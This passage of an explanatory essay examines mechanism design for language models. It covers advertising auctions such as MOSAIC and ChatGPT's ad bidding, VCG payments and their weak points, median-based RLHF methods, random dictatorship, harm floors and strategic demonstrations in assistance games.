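Charging labelers for their influence would be odd because they are paid for their work, and the usual question is how to reward their effort. Advertisers expect to pay for influence, so most research on payments for language models deals with them.

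*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction that runs once for every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model adds at each step. In the paper's example, the fictitious Maui Airlines and Stingray Resort share one advertisement. Each advertiser supplies a single bid and a language model that writes the way the advertiser would like. The auction averages the models' probabilities for the next token, weighted by the bids. If the resort bids 3 and the airline bids 1, and their models give a certain token probabilities of 60 and 20 per cent respectively, that token appears with a probability of 50 per cent.

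The payment adapts Vickrey's idea. Suppose that at one step the resort wants only the word "resort", the airline wants only "fly", and the airline bids 1. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.4. It prints "fly" if the airline's share of the bids is larger than that number, and "resort" otherwise. The resort must bid at least 1.5 to get its word, because a bid of 1.5 lowers the airline's share to 0.4. If the resort bids 3, it gets its word and pays 1.5, the same as if it had bid 30. It pays nothing if the same word would have appeared without its bid.

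This guarantees that a higher bid moves the probabilities towards those of the advertiser's own model, and that an advertiser pays more only when it gets an improvement. Some ways of mixing models don't have this property. Dütting and colleagues give an example in which two advertisers both want a token to appear half the time. A rule that averages the logarithms of their probabilities gives the token a 56 per cent chance of appearing when their bids are equal. As one advertiser's bid rises from far below the other's to far above it, the token's chance can therefore move away from the half that both want and then back towards it.

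But the auction is not fully strategyproof. Under the averaging rule, an advertiser can gain quite easily by misreporting its model. Suppose the bids are equal, and the resort wants a word to appear 60 per cent of the time while the airline wants 20 per cent. If both submit honest models, the word appears 40 per cent of the time. If the resort instead submits a model that always picks the word, it appears 60 per cent of the time, just as the resort wanted. The staff misreported their ideal strictness setting in the same way. The researchers exclude such misreports by assuming that the advertisers' models are public knowledge, because they think it implausible that anyone could usefully misreport one.

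Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, make the same objection and add that an advertiser could pay for every word of a sentence about cheap flights to Hawaii, then lose the auction for the word that should have been its name. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) also notes that asking advertisers for their preferences about each token requires more communication than asking about the finished text.

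Soumalias and colleagues have advertisers compete over complete replies. In their mechanism, MOSAIC, the platform's model writes several candidate replies to a user's question. Each advertiser reports a function that scores replies, or a language model from which the platform can work out the scores. The platform then draws one reply at random, favoring those with higher total scores and those its ordinary model would be more likely to write.

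They rule out a VCG payment, on the grounds that nobody can find the best of all possible replies. Yet what they use comes to the same thing on a smaller scale. An honest advertiser's expected net gain in MOSAIC is

τ × log(sum over the candidate replies of q × exp(r/τ)),

where r is the advertiser's reward for a reply, q is the chance that the reply would have had without this advertiser, and τ is the weight of the penalty for departing from the platform's ordinary model. With group 1's numbers from the worked case, this is log(0.31 × exp(1) + 0.69 × exp(0.4)) = 0.627, which is what group 1 kept after an honest report. So MOSAIC's payment is a VCG payment computed over the candidate replies alone. Honesty is dominant even with only a few candidates, though on average over the draw and not for every reply that might come up.

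In tests with Llama-2 7B and invented advertisers, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the researchers' estimate of the ideal result. This took about five times as much computation as an ordinary answer.

The guarantee covers only the scoring of a given set of candidates. To get candidates that mention the advertisers, the platform shows its model a short description written by each advertiser. Soumalias and colleagues say these descriptions should be factual and easy to check, and expect advertisers to optimise them. The payment does not discourage an advertiser from slanting its description to get more favourable candidates.

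MOSAIC also does not guarantee that every advertiser avoids a loss. An advertiser that sees no harm in any of the candidate replies can expect a net gain of at least zero, but one that dislikes some of them, perhaps because they praise a rival, can end up with a net loss. Staying out may be no better, since a reply praising the rival can still appear.

The user reports nothing and pays nothing. MOSAIC takes account of users only by keeping replies close to what the ordinary model would have written, which doesn't ensure that the replies are accurate. In the researchers' example, a user asks how to learn an instrument online. One advertiser, InstaTune, describes itself as a seller of musical instruments and learning aids, but the reply says it offers apps, software and games.

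### Advertising auctions in ChatGPT

Auctions for advertising in chatbots are now in use, though not the kind these researchers designed. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states that ads are labeled, appear separately from ChatGPT's answers, and do not influence them. Advertisers therefore compete only for a place beside the text. OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes the method as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". The same system uses a custom language model to interpret what the user wants over several turns of conversation, according to Osmundson (2026) in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.

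In the standard version of such an auction, the platform multiplies each bid by a relevance score. An advertiser who bids 4 dollars a click with a relevance of 0.8 scores 3.2, which beats the 2.5 scored by one who bids 5 dollars with a relevance of 0.5. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, about 3.13 dollars a click. With one place to fill, an advertiser does best by bidding what a click is worth to it, for the same reason as in Vickrey's auction. This assumes that OpenAI follows the standard version and that advertisers can't manipulate their relevance scores.

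In spring 2026, advertisers on ChatGPT could bid between 3 and 5 dollars a click (Digiday, *OpenAI turns on cost-per-click ads inside ChatGPT*). That autumn, OpenAI changed what it asks them to report, replacing two kinds of maximum bid with targets for average cost (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets*). An email told advertisers that the bidding options would change on 9 November (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options*).

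The change weakens the case for honesty, even if the underlying auction stays the same. An advertiser can set an honest maximum bid by stating the most that a click is worth to it, but there is no honest value for an average cost, because every advertiser would like it to be lower. The advertiser has to guess how OpenAI's software will turn the target into bids, and may do better by naming a lower figure than it would accept.

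### Collusion and false identities

With VCG payments, no one can profit by lying alone, but people who lie together still can. Suppose the choice is only between the cautious and the quick version. Legal would pay 100 dollars for the cautious one, while Sales and Marketing would each pay 30 for the quick one. If all three are honest, the cautious version wins by 100 to 60. If Sales alone claims that the quick version is worth 150, that version wins, but Sales pays 70, the difference between Legal's loss and Marketing's gain.

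If Marketing also claims 150, neither it nor Sales pays anything. Without Sales, the quick version would still have won by 150 to 100, so Sales has not changed the outcome, and the same is true of Marketing. Both get the version they want, Legal loses a version worth 100 to it, and the total value falls from 100 to 60.

Sun and colleagues impose a common scale, which rules out claims of this size but doesn't prevent collusion. The table gives group 1's net utility when a third group with the same preferences joins the worked example.

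| | Group 3 honest | Group 3 reports (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 honest | 0.715 | 0.773 |
| Group 1 reports (1, 0) | 0.697 | 0.758 |

If both lie, each gets 0.758 instead of 0.715, and group 2's net utility falls from 0.450 to 0.336. But each would do even better by staying honest while the other lies, so they need a way to enforce their agreement, such as showing each other their reports before sending them. A provider that keeps reports secret, even afterwards, makes such agreements harder to enforce. The pact between Sales and Marketing is more stable because neither gains by backing out.

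A single group can collude without having to trust another group by registering under two names. In the original case with two groups, group 1 keeps 0.627 if it is honest. If it reports its true preferences under two names, it pays twice but keeps 0.671. Claiming two members under a single name would leave it with only 0.583, because it would then pay for its whole influence at once. With two names, each payment covers only the influence that name adds to the other's.

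A provider can deal with this if it knows its customers. It can check that a hospital exists and has registered only once, and it can treat known allies as one participant who pays for their joint influence. The provider of a public chatbot that anyone can sign up for with an email address can do neither.

### Unequal wealth

The VCG mechanism measures how much people want something by how much they would pay for it. Suppose a hospital and a small clinic share a model. The hospital would pay 100 dollars for a version that is slightly more convenient. The clinic would pay only 30 dollars for a version that would save its staff hours of work, because it has little money to spare. Both report honestly, and the hospital's version is chosen. The theorem holds, but the mechanism maximises total value in dollars, which is a poor guide to who needs what.

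An operator that knows which participants are poor can correct for this without making lying profitable. It can announce in advance that it will count each of the clinic's dollars as four. The clinic's version then wins by 120 to 100, and the clinic pays 25 dollars, the smallest report that would still have won. Honesty remains the dominant strategy as long as nobody can change their own weight. That is hard to secure, because an operator who asks people about their income gives them a reason to understate it.

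Giving everyone the same number of points to spend instead of money looks fairer still, though points deter exaggeration only if people can use the leftovers for something else, such as later decisions. Otherwise, people lose nothing by spending them all.

Differences in wealth can also give groups a reason to lie. Sun and colleagues assume that each unit of payment lowers every group's utility by one unit, and their common scale gives every group's favourite response the same value per member. Suppose that group 1 is rich, so each unit of payment lowers its utility by only half a unit. Its utility is then 0.649 if it is honest and 0.669 if it lies, so it lies. A group that is short of money may instead understate its preferences to reduce its payment. The provider could let groups state their values in money, but then the hospital would again outbid the clinic.

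### Where the money goes

In the worked case, the two groups pay 0.122 in total, about 9 per cent of what the model is worth to them. If they don't get that money back, they may be better off without the mechanism. Without payments, both groups would exaggerate as much as the scale allows, with group 1 reporting (1, 0) and group 2 reporting (0, 1). The lies would cancel out, and the model would give each response half the time. That is worth 0.7 to group 1 and 0.6 to group 2, compared with 0.627 and 0.561 when both report honestly and make the payments. Lies don't always cancel out, but a provider should compare the harm they do with the money it would collect to prevent them.

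The money need not be lost. A provider can put the payments toward its training costs, which it has to recover anyway, and inside a company they only move money between budgets. But the size of the payments depends on how much the groups affect each other, so they may total far more or far less than the training cost.

Handing the money back gives a group a new reason to lie if its rebate depends on its own report. Group 1's rebate can therefore depend only on group 2's report, and vice versa. The table shows the total payments if each group either has the preferences from the worked case or is indifferent between A and B.

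| | Group 2 prefers B | Group 2 indifferent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 prefers A | 0.122 | 0.043 |
| Group 1 indifferent | 0.074 | 0 |

Group 1's rebate must be the same throughout each column, and group 2's the same throughout each row. If the rebates returned all the money in all four cases, the two diagonals of the table would have equal sums. They sum to 0.122 and 0.117, so no rebates can return all the money in every case. Sun and colleagues proved that every payment rule that makes honesty dominant is the VCG payment plus an amount of this kind, so no other such rule can do it either.

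The provider can return part of the money. With the three groups from the collusion example, it could give each group a third of what it would have collected from the other two alone, which would return 0.105 of the 0.160 they pay. It could send the rest to a charity or anyone else with no influence on the training, provided the groups don't care who receives it.

If the provider keeps the payments, it has a financial interest in the result. It collects 0.122 from two groups that disagree, but would collect only 0.071 if both had group 1's preferences, so it earns more by combining groups that disagree. It can also cheat by inventing bids. In the auction for an hour of the assistant's time, a provider that has seen the bids of 6 and 4 could add a fake bid of 5 and collect an extra dollar. Bidders who suspect this will bid less than the hour is worth to them, so the payments encourage honest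 bids only if bidders trust the provider.

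## Can people be kept honest without payments?

Payments keep people honest only if everyone can afford them, trusts whoever collects them and reports without colluding with others. An operator who can't count on these conditions has to drop a different assumption of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such as the assumption that people may rank the outcomes in any order. In the office with the shared assistant, for instance, nobody whose ideal strictness is 7 would choose 2 over 4. Restricting rankings in this way is enough to make a very simple rule strategyproof.

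### The median rule

The five ideals in the office are 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. If the operator uses the middle report instead of the average, the setting is 4. The person at 7 would like a higher setting, but any report above 4 leaves the setting at 4, and a report below 4 lowers it. The person at 2 can change the setting only by reporting more than 4, which raises it. The person at 4 already has their ideal. Extending the scale to 20, which moved the strategic average from 4 to 7, leaves this setting at 4.

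We can also see this by fixing the other four reports. For the person at 7, these are 2, 3, 4 and 9, so the setting will be between 3 and 4 whatever this person reports. An honest report gets them 4, the closest they can get to 7. Wojtowicz and colleagues state the general principle, citing work published in 1990. A mechanism is strategyproof exactly when other people's reports alone determine each person's options, and each person gets their favourite among those options.

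Unlike VCG payments, the median rule also withstands collusion. To raise the setting above 4, at least one of the people at 2, 3 and 4 would have to report a higher number, and that person would end up worse off. A person can still manipulate the rule with false identities. If the person at 7 registers under two extra names and reports 7 each time, the median of the seven reports becomes 7.

The rule requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one best setting and likes settings less the further they are from it in either direction. Dislike can grow faster on one side than the other, so someone at 7 may mind 6 more than 9. Suppose instead that the person at 9 wants either a very careful assistant or one that hardly ever interrupts, and most dislikes anything in between. If they report 0 instead of 9, the median falls from 4 to 3, which they prefer.

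In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin described a family of such rules. The designer adds fixed numbers to the reports, one fewer than there are people, and takes the median of them all. With five people and four fixed numbers at 0, the result is the lowest report. With two fixed numbers at each end of the scale, the result is the ordinary median. The direct version of the averaging rule, with its fixed numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, also belongs to this family. Moulin proved that these are the only strategyproof rules that ask only for people's ideals, treat everyone alike and never pick a setting that everyone would agree to change.

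In the office, the median maximizes social welfare because its sum of distances, 11, is the smallest possible. This assumes that everyone minds each step equally. If the person at 9 minded each step ten times as much as anyone else did, the best setting for the group would be 9, but the median rule would still return 4.

### More than one setting

An operator could choose each of an assistant's many settings separately, by taking the median of people's preferences. This stays strategyproof if those preferences are separable, meaning that what people want on one setting doesn't depend on the others. According to Stanford University's chapter, labelers' preferences about chatbots often aren't separable, because a very helpful response may necessarily carry some risk of harm.

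Suppose three people vote on whether the assistant may send emails, and separately on whether it must ask first. The first person most prefers emails with permission, then no emails, then emails without permission. The second wants emails without permission, and the third wants neither emails nor permission requests. If all three vote honestly, emails pass and the permission rule fails, each by two votes to one, so the first person gets their worst outcome. If the first person votes against emails instead, emails fail and that person gets their second choice.

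Even with separable preferences, deciding each issue separately can leave everyone worse off. Suppose three people each want a different new feature. Each feature is worth 3 to the person who wants it and −1 to each of the other two, who find it inconvenient. Majority votes reject all three features by two to one, so everyone gets 0. Adopting all three would have given each person 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

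### A median of labelers' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the median to RLHF in a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is here the set of feature weights that makes a labeler's recorded choices most probable. The developer takes four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons alone.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, containing every set of weights that fits the labeler's choices well enough to be plausible. It is narrow for features that the comparisons tested thoroughly and wide for the rest.
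3. Pick one plausible set of weights for each labeler and take the median on each feature separately. Doing this for every possible pick gives a set of plausible medians.
4. For each way the model could behave, find the plausible median that gives that behaviour its lowest value. Then train the model to behave in the way whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose three labelers give caution weights of −0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, and the developer can set the model's caution anywhere from −1 to 1. If the developer knows the weights exactly and uses their median, 0.2, the model becomes as cautious as possible because the median is positive. Labeler 1, who dislikes caution, gains nothing by claiming a weight of −2, since the median is still 0.2. If the developer added up the weights instead, the same lie would change the total from 0.5 to −0.9 and make the model as incautious as possible.

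Comparisons reveal weights only roughly, so labelers again have a small reason to lie. Suppose each estimate could be wrong by 0.3. Labeler 2's weight and the median could then each be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5. Both more and less caution have a negative value in the worst case, so the developer leaves the setting at 0. If labeler 2 instead makes choices that suggest a weight of 0.6, the plausible medians run from 0.3 to 0.9, the setting rises to 1, and labeler 2 gains 0.2. If estimates could be wrong by only 0.1, the whole range from honest answers would have been positive. The setting would have risen to 1 anyway, and labeler 2 would have had nothing to gain by lying.

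The method is therefore approximately strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the gain from lying for labeler i is at most

C × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes, d the number of features, k the number of labelers, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails, which the developer chooses. The coverage term κᵢ is large if the model's behaviour could depend on features that labeler i's comparisons barely tested. Labelers can't influence it, because it depends only on the pairs the developer shows them. It has to allow for every possible behaviour of the model, since a lie could lead to any of them. The constant C doesn't depend on n or k, but according to the proof it includes a factor of at least 4, which grows exponentially with the largest score an output can have.

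More comparisons per labeler shrink this bound slowly, and more labelers don't shrink it at all. Community Alignment, a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses, has over 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 people, or roughly 65 each. With 15 features, 2,387 labelers and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the square root alone is about 0.63, while the choice between outputs a and b in the earlier example was worth only 0.25 to labeler 1. Reducing the square root to 0.063 would take about 6,500 comparisons from every labeler.

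### What the hyperrectangle assumption demands

The guarantee also assumes that the developer can combine any level of detail with any level of caution, and likewise for every other feature. Geometrically, the average feature scores of all possible models must fill a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions. The sign of each median then determines each feature independently, and labelers who misstate the sign of a weight can only move that feature against their own wishes.

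The earlier outputs a (1/2 on detail and 1/2 on caution) and b (3/4 and 0) don't meet this condition. A model that mixes the two can gain detail only by losing caution, so its possible averages form a line. An example with three labelers shows what can then go wrong, even if the developer knows all the reported weights exactly.

| | Detail weight | Caution weight | Value of a | Value of b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
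| Labeler 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Labeler 3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Median, all honest | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Median if labeler 1 reports a detail weight of 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

If all three labelers report honestly, the outcome is a. If labeler 1 exaggerates their interest in detail, the outcome changes to b, and labeler 1 gains 0.05 while the three labelers' total falls from 2.20 to 1.95.

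Real chatbots probably violate the assumption often. For example, a complete answer to a question about making a bomb can't be harmless. A developer could look for features that vary independently, but labelers may not value those features additively, as the method requires.

### How much welfare the median can lose

Without the hyperrectangle, a strategyproof method with k labelers may achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare. With it, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss in average welfare by

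C × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C × k × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) × κ*.

The first term is the loss from using the median instead of the mean, and it falls as the number of labelers grows. The second comes from errors in estimating the weights. The coverage term κ* is milder than κᵢ because it concerns only the best behaviour for the group, though it uses the labeler whose comparisons cover that behaviour worst. The factor k means that larger groups need more comparisons from each labeler. To go from 10 labelers to 100 without increasing the second term, each labeler must provide about a hundred times as many comparisons, which is a thousand times as many in total.

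The first term also relies on an assumption that the theorem doesn't state. The proof treats the median and mean of people's weights as nearly equal in a large group, which is true if preferences are spread evenly around the mean but not if they are skewed. In the admissions chatbot example, mentioning the Pell Grant raises average utility by 1.2 units, but the median customer loses 1 unit. Under the median method, the chatbot would therefore stop mentioning the grant, and more labelers or comparisons wouldn't correct this.

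Kleine Buening and colleagues give proofs but no experiments, and nobody appears to have tested the method on a real language model. A test would need far more comparisons from each labeler than developers usually collect. It would also have to show that the model's features vary independently enough for the guarantee to be meaningful.

### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside how to estimate people's weights and ask which rules are strategyproof once people have reported them. The developer uses each person's report only to work out which of a question's two responses they prefer, then counts that preference as a vote. The counting rule can differ between questions, as long as an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely and a unanimous vote always decides the question. The developer could use a simple majority for most questions but require 90 per cent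 support for a response that might be dangerous.

Let g be how much more a person values the first response to a question than the second, and let f be the result of the vote, from −1 (always the second response) to 1 (always the first). Compared with a model that tosses a coin, the person's welfare is

½ × the average of f × g over all questions.

Someone who is nearly indifferent and someone who feels strongly both cast one vote, so exaggeration changes nothing. A false vote can only move f away from what the person wants on that question. It can't help them on other questions, because each question has its own vote and the formula adds up the results. Linear utility thus rules out the linked preferences that caused trouble in the vote about emails.

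Voters don't have to answer every question a chatbot might receive, because the developer can predict their votes from their weights. But predictions based on a limited number of comparisons can be wrong. A labeler with a slight preference might then exaggerate it so that the developer gets its direction right, as labeler 2 did with the caution setting.

### Turning a lottery over people into one model

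Random dictatorship is one way of counting these votes. If 75 per cent of people prefer the first response, the model gives that response 75 per cent of the time. On average, each person is as well off as if one person were drawn at random and that person's ideal model were used for all questions. A developer could do that by training a model for each person, but Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single set of parameters is enough.

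With only one question, matching the vote is easy. If the first response scores 1.1 higher than the second, the model gives the first response 75 per cent of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. With many questions, one set of weights usually can't match every vote, but it can match a summary called the model's impact. For each question, the developer multiplies the difference between the two responses' features by the chance of the first response minus one half. The impact is the average of these products over all questions. The model affects a person's welfare only through this average.

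The developer calculates the impact of each person's ideal model, averages these impacts, and looks for parameters that produce the average. The theorem guarantees that such parameters exist unless the target lies at the edge of what any model can do. For example, if there is only one question and everyone prefers the first response, the target is 100 per cent and the gap between the scores would have to be infinite. Even when the target is at the edge, the developer can come as close to it as they like.

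The match holds only for averages, so it may not preserve the 90 per cent rule. If a developer turned that vote into a single set of parameters, the resulting model might give the dangerous response more often than the vote allowed and offset this with its answers to other questions. The safeguard would then have failed even though everyone's calculated welfare was unchanged.

The more basic drawback is that votes don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose nine people each gain 1 from the first response rather than the second, while a tenth loses 100. The second response is better by 91 in total, so always choosing it beats a coin toss by 45.5. Random dictatorship chooses the first response nine times in ten and does 36.4 worse than a coin toss on average, while a majority vote always chooses it and does 45.5 worse. These losses grow without limit as the tenth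 person's stake grows. Random dictatorship's guarantee of at least 1/k of the best welfare doesn't apply here, because values are measured relative to the coin toss and can be negative.

### Results on four sets of preferences

To see how much welfare random dictatorship loses in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted weights to choices that people had made in four earlier studies:

| Subject | What people compared | Data |
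| --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney allocation | Two patients, described by 5 features | About 400 choices per person |
| Food donation | Two possible recipients, described by 7 features | 19 people connected with a Pittsburgh food charity, 45 choices each |
| Moral Machine | Two groups in a trolley problem, drawn from 20 character types | People with 100 to 500 choices each |
| Community Alignment | Two chatbot responses, reduced to 15 features | 2,387 annotators with at least 20 choices each |

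On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which features counted in someone's favour but differed over how much. On trolley problems and chatbot responses, many also disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against. Wojtowicz and colleagues report that random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare on these datasets, and lost less where majorities were larger. None of the four datasets contained the extreme case in which one person loses a great deal while many others gain slightly. When people chose consistently, random dictatorship also spread welfare more evenly than pooled RLHF or the model with the highest total welfare.

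Even so, pooled RLHF, random dictatorship and the model with the highest total welfare all left some Community Alignment annotators worse off than they would have been with a model choosing at random. These annotators' disagreements with the model's behaviour were strong enough to outweigh their agreements with it. Maximising total welfare did not prevent this, since a large enough gain to others can justify any loss.

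These results come from calculations on fitted preferences. The researchers did not train a chatbot, and the people who made the choices had nothing to gain by lying. A patient who knew that the answers would decide who received a kidney might answer differently.

### What harm floors cost

To protect people who would otherwise lose out, a developer can set a harm floor, a minimum level of welfare for each person. The developer then picks the model with the highest total welfare among those that keep everyone above the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. The floor might be the welfare a person would get from a random model, the welfare they would get from a random dictatorship, or 95 per cent of the best they could have had.

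On the Community Alignment dataset, the welfare floors worked as intended, but raising them lowered average welfare. A few annotators accounted for most of this loss, and everyone else would have been better off without them in the dataset. For example, suppose ten people face a single question and one disagrees with the rest. If the floor guarantees that no one does worse than under a random model, the question must be settled by a coin toss, and the other nine lose everything they could have gained. A developer who chooses the labelers can avoid this loss by excluding the people the floor would protect.

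Harm floors also restore people's incentive to exaggerate. Suppose that, on each of two questions, nine people each value the first response at 1 more than the alternative. A tenth person gains 1 from the first response to question 1 but loses 0.5 from the first response to question 2. The developer promises that nobody will do worse than if coin tosses decided the responses.

| | Tenth person honest | Tenth person claims to gain only 0.1 on question 1 |
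| --- | --- | --- |
| First response to question 1 | 100% | 100% |
| First response to question 2 | 100% | 60% |
| Tenth person's true gain over coin tosses | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Gain for each of the other nine | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The tenth person has told the truth about which responses they prefer but understated the first question's value to them. The model then appears to harm them, so the developer has to compensate them on the second question. This lie would have had no effect if people had voted on each question, but a developer who enforces a harm floor has to measure the strength of people's preferences to know who needs protection. Wojtowicz and colleagues present floors as a way to distribute welfare, not as a strategyproof mechanism.

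### Does a large population keep people honest?

People may not bother to game a mechanism if they can gain almost nothing by it. Suppose a thousand people hold each of the five ideals and the operator averages all 5,000 reports. Someone whose ideal is 7 but who reports 10 now raises the setting by 0.0006, instead of the 0.6 possible with only five people.

Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish made this idea precise in *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019). A mechanism is strategyproof in the large if a person's expected gain from misreporting shrinks towards zero as the population grows. This expectation assumes that everyone else's reports are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, and the condition must hold for every such distribution.

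Having many participants helps keep people honest only when a lie has to work by changing something everyone shares, such as a price. Suppose an operator auctions many hours of an assistant's time and all winners pay the same price per hour. A bidder who wants several hours may understate the value of the last one to lower the price of all of them, but with thousands of bidders this has almost no effect on the price. If winners pay their own bids instead, someone who values an hour at 80 dollars when the going price is about 50 can save nearly 30 dollars by bidding just above 50, however many other bidders there are.

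Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in pooled RLHF with noisy labels, a labeler's gain from exaggerating is proportional to their share of the total weight, though it never quite reaches zero. With two labelers, labeler 1 gained about 0.05 by choosing b every time. In a pool of 2,387 with equal weights, the same lie would gain about 0.00005. If everyone lied this way, the model would approach a random dictatorship, under which no one could gain by exaggerating further.

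Averaging is more vulnerable, because individually negligible lies can add up. Each of the 5,000 people still does slightly better by exaggerating. If they all exaggerate, the setting moves from 5 to 4, or to 7 on the longer scale, as it did with five people. A large population therefore protects the average only if most people ignore very small gains or prefer to be honest.

One person can also have a lot of influence in a large population if the method adds up people's stated values without capping them. The same can happen when only three labelers in a pool of thousands answered questions in a particular language, because each then has a third of the weight on those questions. The bound for Pessimistic Median of MLEs doesn't improve with more labelers, because it allows for the case where one labeler's weight is the median.

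Close contests are another exception. When a developer always uses the top-scoring output, a labeler in a large pool will rarely decide the result, but one who does may gain a lot. Azevedo and Budish's definition averages over these cases, but someone who has seen the other votes knows whether theirs will matter. In one chatbot ranking, 2 votes out of 57,477 were enough to change the leader.

The definition also assumes that people report independently. If a thousand labelers follow the same advice from an online forum, they all exaggerate in the same direction, and their combined influence shrinks only if the rest of the population grows faster than the forum.

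## Can people's own actions reveal what they want?

Under most of the rules so far, people state their preferences and face no penalty for lying. An assistant could instead learn by watching what people do. Anyone who acts against their own wishes to mislead it has to live with the results, and if those results are bad enough, that person would be better off acting naturally.

### Learning one person's goal

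The game with paperclips and staples is what researchers call an assistance game, in which the human and the robot share a reward that only the human knows. Working alone, the human would make one of each item only if they valued the two exactly equally. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed, the human makes one of each to teach the robot whenever the paperclip weight is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

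They also ran simulations in which a person steered a robot around a grid with rewards in several places. Someone who cared only about immediate reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there. Someone who was teaching the robot visited the other good spots too, and the robot learned their preferences more accurately. Unnatural behaviour therefore doesn't prove that someone is lying, because they may be teaching.

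Researchers have since solved much larger games with one person. Earlier work handled about ten possible goals at most, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) covers a repeated game in which the human sees something that the assistant can learn only from the human's actions. In the long run, its algorithms achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the value of the best joint plan. The researchers prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

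### Why cooperation breaks down with several people

When a robot maximises the sum of several people's utilities, the game is no longer fully cooperative. People can exaggerate their preferences through their actions, just as the office staff did through their reports.

Suppose an assistant watches three colleagues handle ten customer requests each, then takes over the work. The first colleague would like 3 of every ten customers to get a phone call rather than an email, the second would like 4, and the third would like 5. If each of them works the way they prefer, the assistant copies the average and phones 4 of every ten. If the third colleague phones 8 customers instead, the average rises to 5, which is that colleague's ideal, but the total distance between the assistant's number and the three ideals grows from 2 to 3.

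Fickinger and colleagues show that a common family of learning methods has this weakness. The robot describes behaviour by its features, such as the number of phone calls, and assumes that everyone is pursuing the same reward with some random error. It then finds the feature weights that make all the demonstrations as probable as possible. At the best fit, the robot's own expected features equal the average of the demonstrators' features. With N people, a manipulator should therefore aim for a demonstration whose features are

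N × (the features they want from the robot) − (the sum of the others' features).

For the person at 5, that is 3 × 5 − (3 + 4) = 8 calls. In general, the manipulator acts as if they like or dislike something more than they do.

With a moving robot, the manipulator also has to find a path that produces the right features. Fickinger and colleagues describe a demonstration by how often the person is in each place and takes each action at each moment. These frequencies must obey linear constraints, because anyone who leaves one place has to arrive in another. Getting as close as possible to the target is therefore a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. In voting, the difficulty of working out a lie offers some protection against manipulation, but it offers little here. However, the manipulator needs to know what the others will demonstrate, and the solution can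 be a mixture of paths that no single demonstration matches exactly.

In an earlier version of the work, Fickinger and colleagues tested the idea on a 5-by-6 grid with three features. The manipulator valued the first two features about equally and the third not at all. It did best by acting honestly when the other person valued only the first feature, but by acting unnaturally when the other person valued only the third.

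### Demonstrations with real consequences

The remedy is to collect demonstrations that matter to the people who give them. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial if people obtain a large enough part of their reward through their own actions. Let τᵢ be person i's demonstration, τ₋ᵢ everyone else's, g the rule that turns demonstrations into the robot's behaviour, and Rᵢ person i's reward function. Person i chooses τᵢ to maximise

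β × Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))].

E is the expected value, since the robot's behaviour may involve chance. The weight β measures how much people care about the direct results of their demonstration compared with what the robot does later. When β = 0, the demonstration is only a message to the robot, and Gibbard's theorem applies.

In the phone example, each extra call takes the person at 5 one call further from their own ideal and brings the assistant a third of a call closer to it. Lying therefore loses the person β per call and gains them 1/3, so honesty is better for them whenever β is above 1/3.

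A similar argument works for any rule the robot might use. Suppose that every dishonest demonstration is worse for the person than their best one by at least γ, and that the robot's behaviour is worth between 0 and M to them. By lying, they lose at least βγ and gain at most M, so if β is larger than M/γ, honesty is best whatever the others do. If all rewards are whole numbers, γ is at least 1, so it is enough for β to exceed M. The published proposition defines M as the largest reward for a single step, but the argument only works if M is an upper limit on the total value of what the robot does, which can be much larger. People with several equally good demonstrations can still choose among them strategically, but none of those misrepresents what they like best.

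This guarantee requires no payments and no restrictions on people's preferences, but it holds only if people care far more about their own demonstration than about the robot's later behaviour. If M is 10 and γ is 0.5, they must care more than twenty times as much. A robot that matters so little to the people it serves may not be worth building. The guarantee also requires a larger β when someone values their best two options almost equally, because they then lose very little by lying.

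High stakes also discourage helpful teaching. The human who valued paperclips at 0.52 gave up 0.04 to teach the robot and gained 3.2. If they weighted their own work more than 80 times as heavily as the robot's, they would make two paperclips, and the robot would then make the wrong thing.

### Three voters and three options

Fickinger and colleagues also measured how much it helps when the stakes are smaller. For example, three coworkers might be choosing among three ways of working, A, B and C. Each works in one of these ways for a day, and the assistant then adopts the most popular one, breaking ties at random. Each person's values for the three options add up to 1.

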